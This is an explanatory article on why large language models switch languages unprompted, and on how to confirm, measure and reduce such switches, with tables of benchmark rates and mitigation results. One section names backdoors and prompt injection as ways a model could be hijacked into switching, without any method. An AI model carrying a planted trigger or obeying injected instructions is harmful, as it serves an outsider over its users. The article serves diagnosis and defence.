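# Unprompted language switching in large language models as a sign of malfunction or attack

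## What an unprompted language switch is and how a model comes to make one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in dozens of languages, and they occasionally switch between them without being asked. The switch can come in the middle of an answer, or in the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a question in English asks how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model's reasoning begins in English and finds that the least common multiple is 60. The next lines, in Chinese, begin a count of the multiples of 60 between 1 and 100 and rule out 120 as too large. The reasoning then returns to English and concludes that only 60 qualifies. The model gives the user the correct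 answer in English.

The arithmetic here is correct, and the Chinese sentences advance the argument by one step. But a reader who knows only English may reasonably wonder whether the model is broken or whether someone has tampered with it. Ace Linguist's *Code-Switching for Robots* (2026), a blog post about stray Arabic, Korean and Chinese words in chatbot text, says readers suspect a fault because no human would choose words that way. Whether there is a fault depends on how the foreign words got there.

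### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or a piece of a word. It picks them from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which covers all of its languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 151,936 tokens, of which 94,666 are in Latin script, 27,658 are Chinese or Japanese, and 19,257 belong to other scripts. The rest include digits and punctuation. At every step the model gives every token a score, so it can pick a Chinese token even in the middle of an English sentence, though the chance is nearly always negligible.

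A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is a token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. A low temperature gives the top-scoring token a larger share of the probability, and a high one makes the shares more equal. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Always taking the likeliest token tends to produce dull, repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that drawing from the whole vocabulary sooner or later picks a token from the long, unreliable tail of unlikely ones. As a remedy, it proposed "top-p" or nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026),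 top-p is the default in the chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually applied after the temperature.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show how a model can output a foreign word. The text so far is "the quick brown", p is 0.75, and there are only five candidate tokens, one of which is 狐狸, Chinese for "fox".

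| Next token | Score | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.75 | 66.0% | 41.8% | 32.9% |
| dog | 0.20 | 22.0% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| cube | −0.10 | 12.1% | 17.9% | 21.5% |
| 狐狸 | −0.20 | 0 | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| after | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a temperature of 1, the Chinese word has about a one-in-six chance of being chosen. At 0.5, it falls outside the cut-off and cannot appear. Keeping the temperature at 1 but lowering p to 0.7 also excludes it. These scores are made up, but a real model that is working correctly can also switch languages through random sampling alone.

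Marchisio and colleagues call the place where this happens a confusion point, and they looked for examples in the output of Command R, a model from Cohere. Across 1,500 token positions from fifteen Chinese prompts, they found nine where the text switched to English. An average of 3.56 tokens remained after the cut-off at those nine positions, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. In this very small sample, the switches came where several continuations were about equally likely.

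Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-8B, using a translation test chosen to provoke the error. At 56.74% of confusion points, the wrong-language token was the most likely one, so cautious sampling would not have prevented the switch. A token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases. The two findings are compatible because some switches occur when sampling picks a less likely token, and others occur when the model ranks the wrong-language token first. Rerunning the prompt at temperature zero, where the top-ranked token is always chosen, helps to distinguish the two, although the text may diverge before it reaches the same point.

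A wrong-language token may rank first partly because its vector, the list of numbers that represents it, is long. A token's score is the product of this vector and one for the model's current state, and it grows with the length of the token's vector as well as with how well the two match. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common scripts. This gives Chinese an advantage over, say, Hebrew. Zhang and colleagues point out that vector length cannot explain confusion between Chinese and English, since both have long vectors.

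Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined the layers through which Meta's Llama3-8B computes scores for possible next tokens. In the middle layers, English candidates dominated whatever the language of the prompt. The intended language took over in the last few layers when the reply was correct, but failed to do so at confusion points, where the reply switched to the wrong language. Llama3-8B was trained mostly on English, so the same may not hold for a model trained on a more even mix of languages.

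### Why a switch tends to continue

A whole paragraph in another language alarms people more than a single stray word does, but it often needs no cause beyond that first word. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) explains that once a model has generated a token, that token stays in the text and conditions everything after it. Most written text stays in one language for long stretches, so after one Chinese word the model is more likely to produce another.

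Nie and colleagues tested how much the first wrong token affects the language of the rest of a reply. They found the point where a Llama3-8B reply went wrong and replaced the token there with the one that a multilingual version of the same model would have produced. This raised the share of replies with every line in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version itself reached 96.8%, so replacing one token closed just over half the gap between the two models.

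A model also tends to mix languages when someone plants the switch on purpose. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, cut passages from TED talks to twenty words, translated the second half into Chinese, Spanish, Russian or Hindi, and had a small Llama model continue the text. On an index of language mixing, the continuations scored between 0.59 and 0.81, against 0.02 after all-English text. The fifty most likely next tokens overlapped with those for the English version by only 4% to 11%, depending on the language and the model. The models tested were very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and ten foreign words presumably have a stronger effect than one.

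Larger models show the effect too. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to work through competition mathematics in a given language. With the request alone, the model reasoned in that language 46% of the time. When they also wrote the first sentence of the reasoning in that language, the figure rose to 98%. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same technique to keep a model's reasoning in one language.

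Still, a switch can end by itself. In the counting problem, the reasoning returned to English after a few lines, probably because the English question and opening were still in the context and made English more likely. A long passage in another language need not have a large cause, since a single token may have been enough to start it.

### What training does to the choice of language

The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text in many languages. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns their preferences, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM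 Reasoning* that both supervised fine-tuning and learning from human feedback push the model towards using a single language, because the examples are mostly in one language and people prefer responses in one language.

Reasoning models usually go through one more stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. RLVR replaces the learned preferences with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. In the simplest form, which *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes, the reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails.

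A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before giving the user an answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual format, in which special markers enclose the trace and the answer follows the closing one. Supervised fine-tuning can train on both parts. Sullivan and Koller (2026) stress in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that RLVR in its basic form scores only the answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the wording of the trace. Some developers add a language consistency reward for keeping the trace in the intended language. Without it, a trace half in Chinese gets the same reward as one in English if both end in the right number. Li and colleagues name RLVR as the stage that sets off language mixing, and Wang and colleagues found that traces mix languages while answers mostly keep to the user's. Training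 may do nothing to discourage a switch in the trace, even though several stages discourage one in the answer.

### Switch, mixing, confusion and drift

Researchers use these words loosely, and some use "code-switching" for all of them. It helps to keep them apart.

A language switch is a point where a model's text changes language without an instruction or an evident reason in the conversation. The word "Python" in a Chinese sentence does not count, nor does a French phrase in a French lesson. Li and colleagues also exclude formulas and program code because they belong to no particular language. *OLA* (2026), a study of how models answer people who mix Korean and English, reports clear cases in which Chinese or Cyrillic text appeared in the middle of a reply, although the user had written neither, and the meaning continued without a break. Occasionally the switch occurred inside a Korean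 word, and the pronunciation continued in the new script.

Language mixing is the presence of more than one natural language in a single reasoning trace, whether or not it helps. Language confusion is an answer, or part of one, in a language the user did not want. Marchisio and colleagues distinguish confusion that affects a whole response, a line or a single word. Mixing and confusion overlap, but either can occur without the other. The counting problem contains two switches, so it counts as mixing, but it is not confusion because the user got an English answer. A reply wholly in English to a question in Arabic is confusion, though it contains no switch.

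Language drift is the gradual movement of a model's wording away from ordinary human language during training. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) observed it in systems trained with an outside reward and no constraint on their language, and Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, described dialogue systems that slowly lost both grammar and meaning when training rewarded only success at the task. Sullivan and Koller give an exact definition:

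LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P_human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the reasoning and answers that humans would write for a prompt with those that the model π would write. Nobody can compute the human distribution in practice, so the formula is useful for proofs but not for testing a suspicious transcript. Drift can also occur within one language. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, the text is entirely in English, but the model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. They reasonably leave open whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too and a mixed trace may not be far from human language.

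Calling a model's unprompted language switch "code-switching" assumes a purpose that someone would still have to demonstrate. Bilingual speakers code-switch to be precise, to fill a gap in one language, to save effort, or to show who they are and whom they are talking to. Some model switches look just as sensible, but a switch can be useful without having a purpose.

### Degraded or hijacked

A model is *degraded* if its weights (the numbers fixed in training) or the computation that runs them depart from what the developer intended, and the output suffers. Both conditions must hold. The unlucky draw of 狐狸 spoils a sentence, but the model is not degraded, because its weights and computation are as intended. The counting problem is not a case of degradation either, because the result was right. Bad training data or faulty software can each degrade a model on its own.

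A model is *hijacked* if an outsider, meaning someone other than the developer, the operator or the user, has made it serve their own purposes. Its output may still look excellent, and a competent attacker would probably prefer that. A model can also be both malfunctioning and hijacked, for instance when an attacker only wants to ruin its output.

Most candidate explanations for a given switch involve neither degradation nor hijacking. The sampling may have drawn an unlikely token, or the model may rank foreign tokens too highly because it knows the user's language poorly. Foreign text earlier in the conversation may have influenced the output, or the context may have grown very long. RLVR may have left the model free to mix languages in its reasoning trace. There may also have been no switch, only a language detector that misread a formula, a name or a borrowed word. Degradation could come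 from faulty training data, from a serving fault, which is an error in the software or hardware that runs the finished model, or from a training–inference mismatch, in which the program that generates text and the program that trains on it give the same token different probabilities from the same weights. Hijacking could come from a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, or from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the model reads.

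## Confirming and measuring a switch

Before looking for a cause, someone who thinks a model has switched languages should check that it really did. That takes four steps, in this order:

1. Remove everything that belongs to no particular language or that came from the user.
2. Check which scripts the remaining characters belong to.
3. Run a language identifier, a program that estimates what language a text is in.
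4. Read whatever the script check or the identifier flags.

*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a plan to combine these checks in a large experiment on reasoning traces. The experiment has no results yet.

### Removing what does not count

A naive detector classifies the "sin" in a Chinese sentence about trigonometry as English because it is written in Latin letters. Li and colleagues, who looked for switches between Chinese and English in mathematical reasoning, first remove formulas, digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters. They then remove function names such as "cos" and "ln", single letters, and runs of two or three capitals, which usually label a triangle or a line. These rules also delete "a" and "I", but the detector can still recognize an English sentence from its other words. It should also ignore program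 code and identifiers.

Names, quotations and borrowed words are harder to remove because their spelling does not distinguish them. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that rule-based measures cannot tell them from real confusion. Marchisio and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring capitalised English words, most of which are proper nouns or acronyms. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments on *TLPO*, a method for training models out of language confusion, under two rules. One treated English words in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese text as neutral, and the other counted them as errors. A Korean answer containing the word "server" passes only under the first rule, so anyone checking a transcript should choose a rule beforehand and write it down.

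When a reply includes text that the user supplied, checking it for a language switch requires comparing it with the prompt. If a user writes in Korean to ask for corrections to an English email, the reply can correctly open with a Korean sentence and continue in English. For cases like this, *OLA* uses GPT-4o to separate the requested text from the model's remarks to the user, and checks only the requested text.

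### Checking scripts

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps most scripts in separate ranges, so a few lines of code can find even a single stray character in a long transcript with very little computation. Li and colleagues treat any character from U+4E00 to U+9FFF as Chinese. One of their examples is an English sentence about the ratio of "相似 triangles", where the Chinese word means "similar". A language identifier that gives each line one label would almost certainly label that line English and miss the switch.

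A script check cannot separate English from German, because both use Latin letters. Zhu and Wang therefore never accept script alone as evidence of a switch in pairs such as English and Spanish or English and Swahili. Japanese also uses Chinese characters, so their presence in a Japanese answer is weak evidence of a switch to Chinese.

Marchisio and colleagues supplement the script check with an English word list, which they use to find English words in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese text. In Latin-script languages, they flag only characters from other scripts, so they miss a lone German word in a French answer.

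Checking the finished text is safer than checking single tokens, because some tokens hold only part of a character. Choo and colleagues have the model generate three more tokens before they judge a candidate token, so that any split character is complete.

### How often language identifiers are wrong

For languages that share a script, the usual tool is fastText, a small and fast classifier. It represents each word as a list of numbers built from the word's fragments, averages the lists over the whole text, and turns the average into a probability for each language (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026, *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*). A very short text gives it few words to average, and in a mixed text the language that makes up more of the text tends to dominate the result.

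Language identifiers usually label clean sentences in well-supported languages correctly. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the standard fastText model was right on 95.6% of professionally translated sentences across 70 languages, and 95.9% of the time on web text in 39 languages. Even at that rate, a hundred-line trace in one language could contain four wrong labels.

Language identifiers are less accurate on less common languages and rougher text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven identifiers on 76 languages that all of them cover, using six test sets. F1 scores ranged from 61.6 out of 100 for Google's CLD3 to 91.6 for GlotLID, which builds on fastText. F1 combines the share of a tool's labels for a language that are correct with the share of that language's text it finds. In *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025), GlotLID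 scored 93.3 on translated sentences and 71.8 on tweets. Chatbot prose is usually tidier than tweets, so GlotLID's accuracy on it is probably closer to the higher score. On a smaller sample of the CommonLID tests, GPT-5 scored 91.8, while GlotLID scored 93.5 at a small fraction of the cost. Newer chatbots may do better.

Language identifiers make many more errors on short text. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. GlotLID labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. To avoid such errors, Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than ten characters from their test because they considered them meaningless for the task. Wang and colleagues run fastText on each line of a reasoning trace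 and label the line "unknown" if fastText's confidence is below 0.5. Most of these unknown lines mix languages or consist largely of symbols, so someone investigating a switch should read them rather than discard them.

Language identifiers built for single-language text rarely name both languages in a mixed sentence. Ojo and colleagues tested such tools on sentences that people had written in two languages, taking each tool's two most probable languages as its answer. The highest score for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. The best score was 6% for English and German and below 1% for Chinese and English. The tools usually named one of the two languages.

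Detectors designed for mixed text do better, but they tend to report mixtures in single-language text. Radoła and colleagues built one that assigns a language to each word and penalises every extra language. At its most balanced setting, it identified exactly the right pair for 54% of mixed sentences and the right language for 88% of single-language sentences. Tuning it to catch mixtures raised the first figure to 67% but lowered the second to 4%, because the detector then reported two languages for nearly every sentence. Their mixed sentences came from social media and transcribed conversation, all in Latin script, which is close to the hardest case for this task.

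MixLID, the newest of these tools, labels every word. Hong and colleagues measured the percentage of words that it and three others labelled correctly:

| Language pair | Test set | CLD3 | MaskLID | Polyglot Tagger | MixLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | ACS | 56.4 | 35.9 | 78.2 | 98.0 |
| Indonesian–English | ACS | 31.7 | 19.3 | 38.0 | 92.1 |
| German–English | CodeMixBench | 86.3 | 55.3 | 90.6 | 95.2 |
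| Spanish–English | CodeMixBench | 55.9 | 25.8 | 82.3 | 92.8 |
| Chinese–English | CodeMixBench | 80.5 | 61.6 | 83.9 | 95.5 |

MixLID's training data included examples from the ACS collection, so the CodeMixBench rows are the fairer comparison. MixLID's lead is smaller there but still clear.

Even an accuracy above 90% leaves many errors in a long trace. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), a study of mixed-language reasoning, reports that its word-level method was right 93.3% of the time. At that rate, a trace of 1,000 English words would appear to contain 67 foreign ones. If these were scattered, they would look like 134 switches, since each word would add one switch into the foreign language and one back. Ignoring foreign stretches shorter than, say, three words would remove most of these false switches, along with any real switch of one or two words. For languages with different scripts,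 such as English and Chinese, the script check avoids the problem.

### Reading the flagged passage

In the last step, a reviewer who reads both languages, or at least has a translation, checks whether the foreign words appear anywhere in the prompt, whether they are a name or an established borrowing, and whether the meaning continues across the switch. Reading some unflagged lines also helps, because a line-level check misses single foreign words.

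Human readers also make mistakes. Of the 67,625 lines that more than one of Ortiz Suarez and colleagues' volunteers labelled, 2.3% had truly conflicting labels, many of them over which variety of Arabic a line was in. People also labelled the English phrase "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese and Swahili, presumably because they had marked a whole web page at once.

### Pass rates

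Once a switch is confirmed, the next task is to say how large it is. Marchisio and colleagues' Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of test prompts in 15 languages, uses two pass rates:

Line-level pass rate = responses with no line in a wrong language / all responses

Word-level pass rate = responses with no wrong line and no wrong word / responses with no wrong line

The word-level pass rate (WPR) excludes responses that already failed the line-level check, so that the same error isn't counted twice. This can make a bad model look good. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts entirely in English and the other entirely in Arabic, its line-level pass rate (LPR) is 1% but its WPR is 100%. The benchmark therefore also reports the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR), which is about 2% in this example.

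Other papers use the same names for different quantities. Choo and colleagues' word pass rate is the share of all words in the right script. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* measures the share of tokens in the right language, and its line-level figure is the share of sentences with at least 90% of their tokens in the right language. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) reports error rates for tokens, lines and whole responses, so higher numbers are worse. The differences are large in practice. When Choo and colleagues tested a small Llama model in Korean, 99.84% of its words passed, which suggests a negligible problem, but only 91.02% of its responses were free of wrong words, so about one response in eleven contained at least one.

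### Switch count, share and entropy

Pass rates describe a collection of responses. To describe a single trace, Li and colleagues use three other measures:

- The switch count is the number of changes of language in either direction.
- Tokens between switches is the average distance from one switch to the next.
- The non-prompt share is the fraction of tokens in a language other than the prompt's.

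The name of the middle measure is misleading. For English prompts, Li and colleagues give a value of about 150,000 tokens for the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, although none of its responses to those prompts exceeded 32,768 tokens. The figure must come from dividing the total number of tokens in the test by the number of switches, so it measures how rare switches are, not how long a foreign passage lasts.

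Wang and colleagues use entropy, which measures how evenly a text is divided among languages:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the text in language i, and ln is the natural logarithm. A text in one language has an entropy of zero. For a trace that is 0.5 English, 0.2 French and 0.3 Chinese, the three terms are 0.347, 0.322 and 0.361, so H is about 1.03 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum for three languages is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. With logarithms to base 2, the same trace has an entropy of 1.49 bits, so two papers' figures are comparable only if they use the same base.

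Entropy ignores which language the user wanted. A reply entirely in the wrong language scores zero, the same as a perfect one. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) proposes a variant that treats expected and unexpected languages differently:

H_C = −Σ (1 − p) ln p over expected languages − Σ p ln p over unexpected languages

Suppose the user expects English. A reply that is 90% English and 10% French has the same ordinary entropy, 0.33, as one that is 10% English and 90% French. The variant gives 0.24 for the first and 2.17 for the second. It has no finite value for a reply with no English, so a program that uses it has to handle that case separately.

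### One trace through every measure

In Wang and colleagues' counting problem, a model looks for multiples of 60 up to 100. The trace is short enough to measure by hand. It has five lines, the fourth in Chinese. Excluding digits, symbols, single letters and the abbreviation "LCM", it has 43 English words and about 27 Chinese ones. The Chinese count is approximate because written Chinese has no spaces between words.

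| Measure | Counted in lines | Counted in words |
|---|---|---|
| Share outside the prompt's language | 1 of 5, or 20% | 27 of 70, or 39% |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Switch count | 2 | 2 |
| Length of the Chinese passage | 1 line | 27 words |
| Total length divided by switches | 2.5 lines | 35 words |

The choice of unit nearly doubles the share, from 20% to 39%, so two studies may report these different figures for the same trace. Counting each of the 44 Chinese characters as a unit would raise the share to 51%. Li and colleagues count tokens, which would give another figure that depends on how the model's vocabulary divides the text.

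The pass rates were designed for answers, but they can also be applied to a trace. This trace fails the line-level test because of its fourth line, so the word-level rate excludes it. The model's answer to the user is in English and passes both tests. A reasoning model's trace and answer should be scored separately, because otherwise the Chinese line will count as an error in the answer.

### The same share with different switch counts

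Two traces can have the same share of foreign words and the same entropy, but with those words in very different places. Suppose each trace has 100 lines of ten words, and 100 of the 1,000 words are foreign. In one trace, the foreign words fill ten consecutive lines. In the other, one foreign word appears in the middle of every line.

| Measure | One passage | Scattered words |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words outside the prompt's language | 10% | 10% |
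| Entropy over words | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Switch count | 2 | 200 |
| Words divided by switches | 500 | 5 |
| Share of lines that a line-level identifier flags | 10% | probably 0% |

The single foreign passage may result from one unlucky token. The scattered words require a hundred separate departures from the main language, so something must be raising the chance of a foreign token throughout the text. Reporting only the share of foreign text would hide this difference. Labeling the language of each line would miss the scattered words completely, even though they are more likely to indicate a persistent cause.

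The right measure depends on the question. The benchmark's pass rates indicate how many users will see an error, and the share of words indicates how much of a text a reader will be unable to follow. The switch count shows how unstable the choice of language is, and it should be divided by length when texts differ in length. Entropy helps compare traces that mix three or more languages, as Wang and colleagues do, but it should be reported with the shares themselves.

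### What to record

Some evidence about a switch is lost if nobody saves it at the time. The most important item is the exact prompt, including the operator's hidden instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the model read. Zhu and Wang plan to store it as the full text the model receives, together with the numerical codes of all input and output tokens. The codes matter because the visible text does not always show how the model divided a word or character. The raw output should stay unedited, with the boundary between trace and answer marked.

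The record should also include the sampling settings: temperature, top-p, any other cut-off, and the random seed if there is one. The model's name is not enough to identify it, since an operator can change the weights or the surrounding software without changing the name. Zhu and Wang list the exact revision and a digital fingerprint of the weights, the tokenizer files, the template that formats the conversation, and the numerical precision. The time of the request and the server that handled it also belong in the record, because a serving fault may affect only some machines.

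A record of a switch should include the position of the first foreign token, counted from the start of the output, and the output's total length. Li and colleagues also log the direction of each switch and the text on either side. If the software provides token probabilities, the record should include those of the leading candidates at that position and at a few positions before it, and whether they were calculated before or after the temperature and cut-off were applied. These probabilities show whether the foreign token was an unlikely draw or the model's first choice, which nobody can tell from the text alone.

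Later attempts to reproduce the switch should go in new entries, leaving the original unchanged. Zhu and Wang use a model in their experiment only if it produces identical output on repeated runs at temperature zero. Running the suspicious prompt repeatedly at the same setting shows whether the switch is repeatable, and the record should include any differences between runs. Someone using a chatbot through an app will have few of these details, but they can save the whole conversation, the time and the model name on the screen, and ask the operator for the rest. They should identify missing details in the record so that nobody later assumes a default setting that may not have applied.

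## How often ordinary answers slip into the wrong language

The next step after confirming a switch is to compare it with a healthy model's behavior. In final answers, the normal rate of language confusion ranges from near zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the language and how the user asks.

### The 2024 benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. They gave each model 2,600 prompts that called for an answer in the prompt's language, and 4,500 English prompts that asked for an answer in another language. The table gives the percentage of responses with every line in the right language. The researchers cut responses off at 100 tokens, so full-length answers would probably have scored lower.

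| Model | Answer in the prompt's language | English prompt, answer in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |

The older Llama models tended to reply in English. Llama 3 did not answer a single Korean prompt entirely in Korean.

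Fine-tuning seems to have caused the wrong-language answers. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the base version of Llama 3 passed the test for answering in the right language 94.7% of the time, and the fine-tuned version passed 12.1% of the time. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning examples were mostly English, so they tested the effect of English-only fine-tuning on the base version of Command R. Its pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%. When other languages made up a tenth of the examples, the rate rose to 98.3%.

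Safety training can do similar damage. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on a modified Llama model with 8 billion parameters. After English-only safety training, the share of answers in the question's language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. So a model can often answer in the wrong language even when its training data contain no errors and its software works correctly.

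### Rates in 2025 and 2026

When given a plain request in a major language, leading models now rarely reply entirely in the wrong language. Most of the remaining errors are stray words and characters. Zhang and colleagues tested for these errors by having commercial models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translation contained no Latin letters, and counted every response with at least one character in the wrong script.

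| Model | Responses with Chinese or Japanese characters | Responses with Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok-4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

The error rates for Latin letters are probably higher here than in ordinary chat, because the prompt includes the English source sentence and a name left in Latin letters counts as an error. At GPT-5-Chat's rate, someone who reads a hundred such translations has about an even chance of finding stray Latin letters in at least one.

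All of these models have successors, and a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. DeepSeek-v3-0324 put Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.14% of its translations, and the later v3.1 did so nearly five times as often.

Small open models slip into the wrong language more often. Choo and colleagues tested four, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On average, 96.7% of responses contained no words in the wrong language if English words were allowed, and 63.3% if they were not. Under the stricter rule, 83.5% of responses passed when the 2024 benchmark's prompts were in the same language as the expected answer, but only 43.9% passed when the prompts were in English and asked for an answer in another language.

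*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other recent models on writing short texts in 203 languages and longer ones in 141. In the longer texts, all five models kept almost perfectly to the requested language when it was one of the best-resourced. They differed clearly only in the languages with the least training text. The prompts allowed the models to refuse, but they produced bad output much more often than they refused. Some of the apparent failures may be detection errors, since language identification tools are also least accurate on these languages.

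Mukherjee and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT replies in the wrong language more than 40 million times a day. They multiplied 2 billion daily queries by a 2% error rate from the 2024 benchmark. Everyday queries are probably easier than the benchmark's, so the true number is probably lower.

### Why greedy decoding is not a cure

Greedy decoding, which means running a model at temperature zero, nearly eliminates language confusion in Command R, but some remains, so random sampling can't be the only cause. Marchisio and colleagues found that 97.2% of the model's responses had no stray English words at temperature zero, compared with 86.5% at a temperature of 1. In Japanese and Chinese, the figure at a temperature of 1 was about 75%.

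In Zhang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B, greedy decoding reduced the share of translations with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so it prevents an error only where the wrong-language token ranks second or lower. At more than half of this model's confusion points, the wrong-language token ranks first.

Suppose a token in the wrong language has a 60% chance at one position, where it ranks first, and a 20% chance at another, where a correct token ranks first. Sampling produces 0.8 errors on average over the two positions, while greedy decoding always produces exactly one because it picks the top-ranked token each time.

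Where an answer slips into the wrong language, a token in the right language is nearly always among the model's top three candidates, but picking it requires a way to identify each candidate's language.

### Where the network settles the language

Nie and colleagues studied Llama3-8B with TunedLens, a tool that converts the network's internal state at any layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. They traced the model's confusion points to the last few layers, where tokens in the intended language fail to outrank English ones.

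They then looked for the neurons responsible. Each layer has 14,336 of these units in its feed-forward part, and each adds a small vector to the state passing through the network. Nie and colleagues scored a neuron by how much it raised the probability of the token at the confusion point:

importance(v) = log P(w | s + v) − log P(w | s)

Here w is the token, v is the neuron's contribution and s is the state without it. The 300 highest-scoring neurons for each confused response were concentrated in the final layers.

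A neuron with a high score may also carry part of the meaning, so turning it off could make the answer worse. Nie and colleagues therefore ran the same prompts through a version of the model with multilingual fine-tuning and picked the 100 neurons whose importance fell most in that version. Setting these to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%. Choosing the 100 neurons with the highest total importance raised it only to 67.1%, and choosing those that most often ranked in the top 300 had no effect.

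The benefit varied by language. Chinese rose from 24.0% to 89.4%, but Korean only from 23.5% to 40.3%. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, though it dropped nine points in Vietnamese and rose six in Turkish.

Nie and colleagues' figures do not support their description of the edited model as on par with the multilingual version for most languages. The multilingual version averages about 98%, and the edited model comes within five points of it in only three languages. The method also needs the multilingual version to find the neurons, and anyone who has that version could use it instead. The experiment is more convincing as evidence of cause, because changing 100 neurons in one model changed the language of many of its answers.

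### Masking the wrong language

Zhang and colleagues' Language Confusion Gate removes wrong-language candidate tokens before sampling, without changing the model's weights. The gate is a small network that uses the model's final internal state to predict which of four groups of tokens may come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or all other scripts.

Zhang and colleagues trained the gate to predict labels derived from the model's own predictions on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. At each position, they divided every token's score by the length of its vector, to remove the advantage of tokens with long vectors, and then applied the usual sampling cut-offs. They labelled a group of tokens 1 if any of its tokens survived and 0 if none did.

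During generation, the gate masks a group only if it has ruled that group out and the sampling settings would otherwise allow one of its tokens. Three further rules limit it:

- It never masks symbols or the "all other scripts" group.
- It always allows the script of the previous token, ignoring symbols.
- It does nothing if the model's leading candidates include no token from a group it would allow.

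The second rule implies that if the gate misses the first foreign token, it may let the passage continue. Even so, it greatly reduced errors on the translation test:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, before → after | Latin, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

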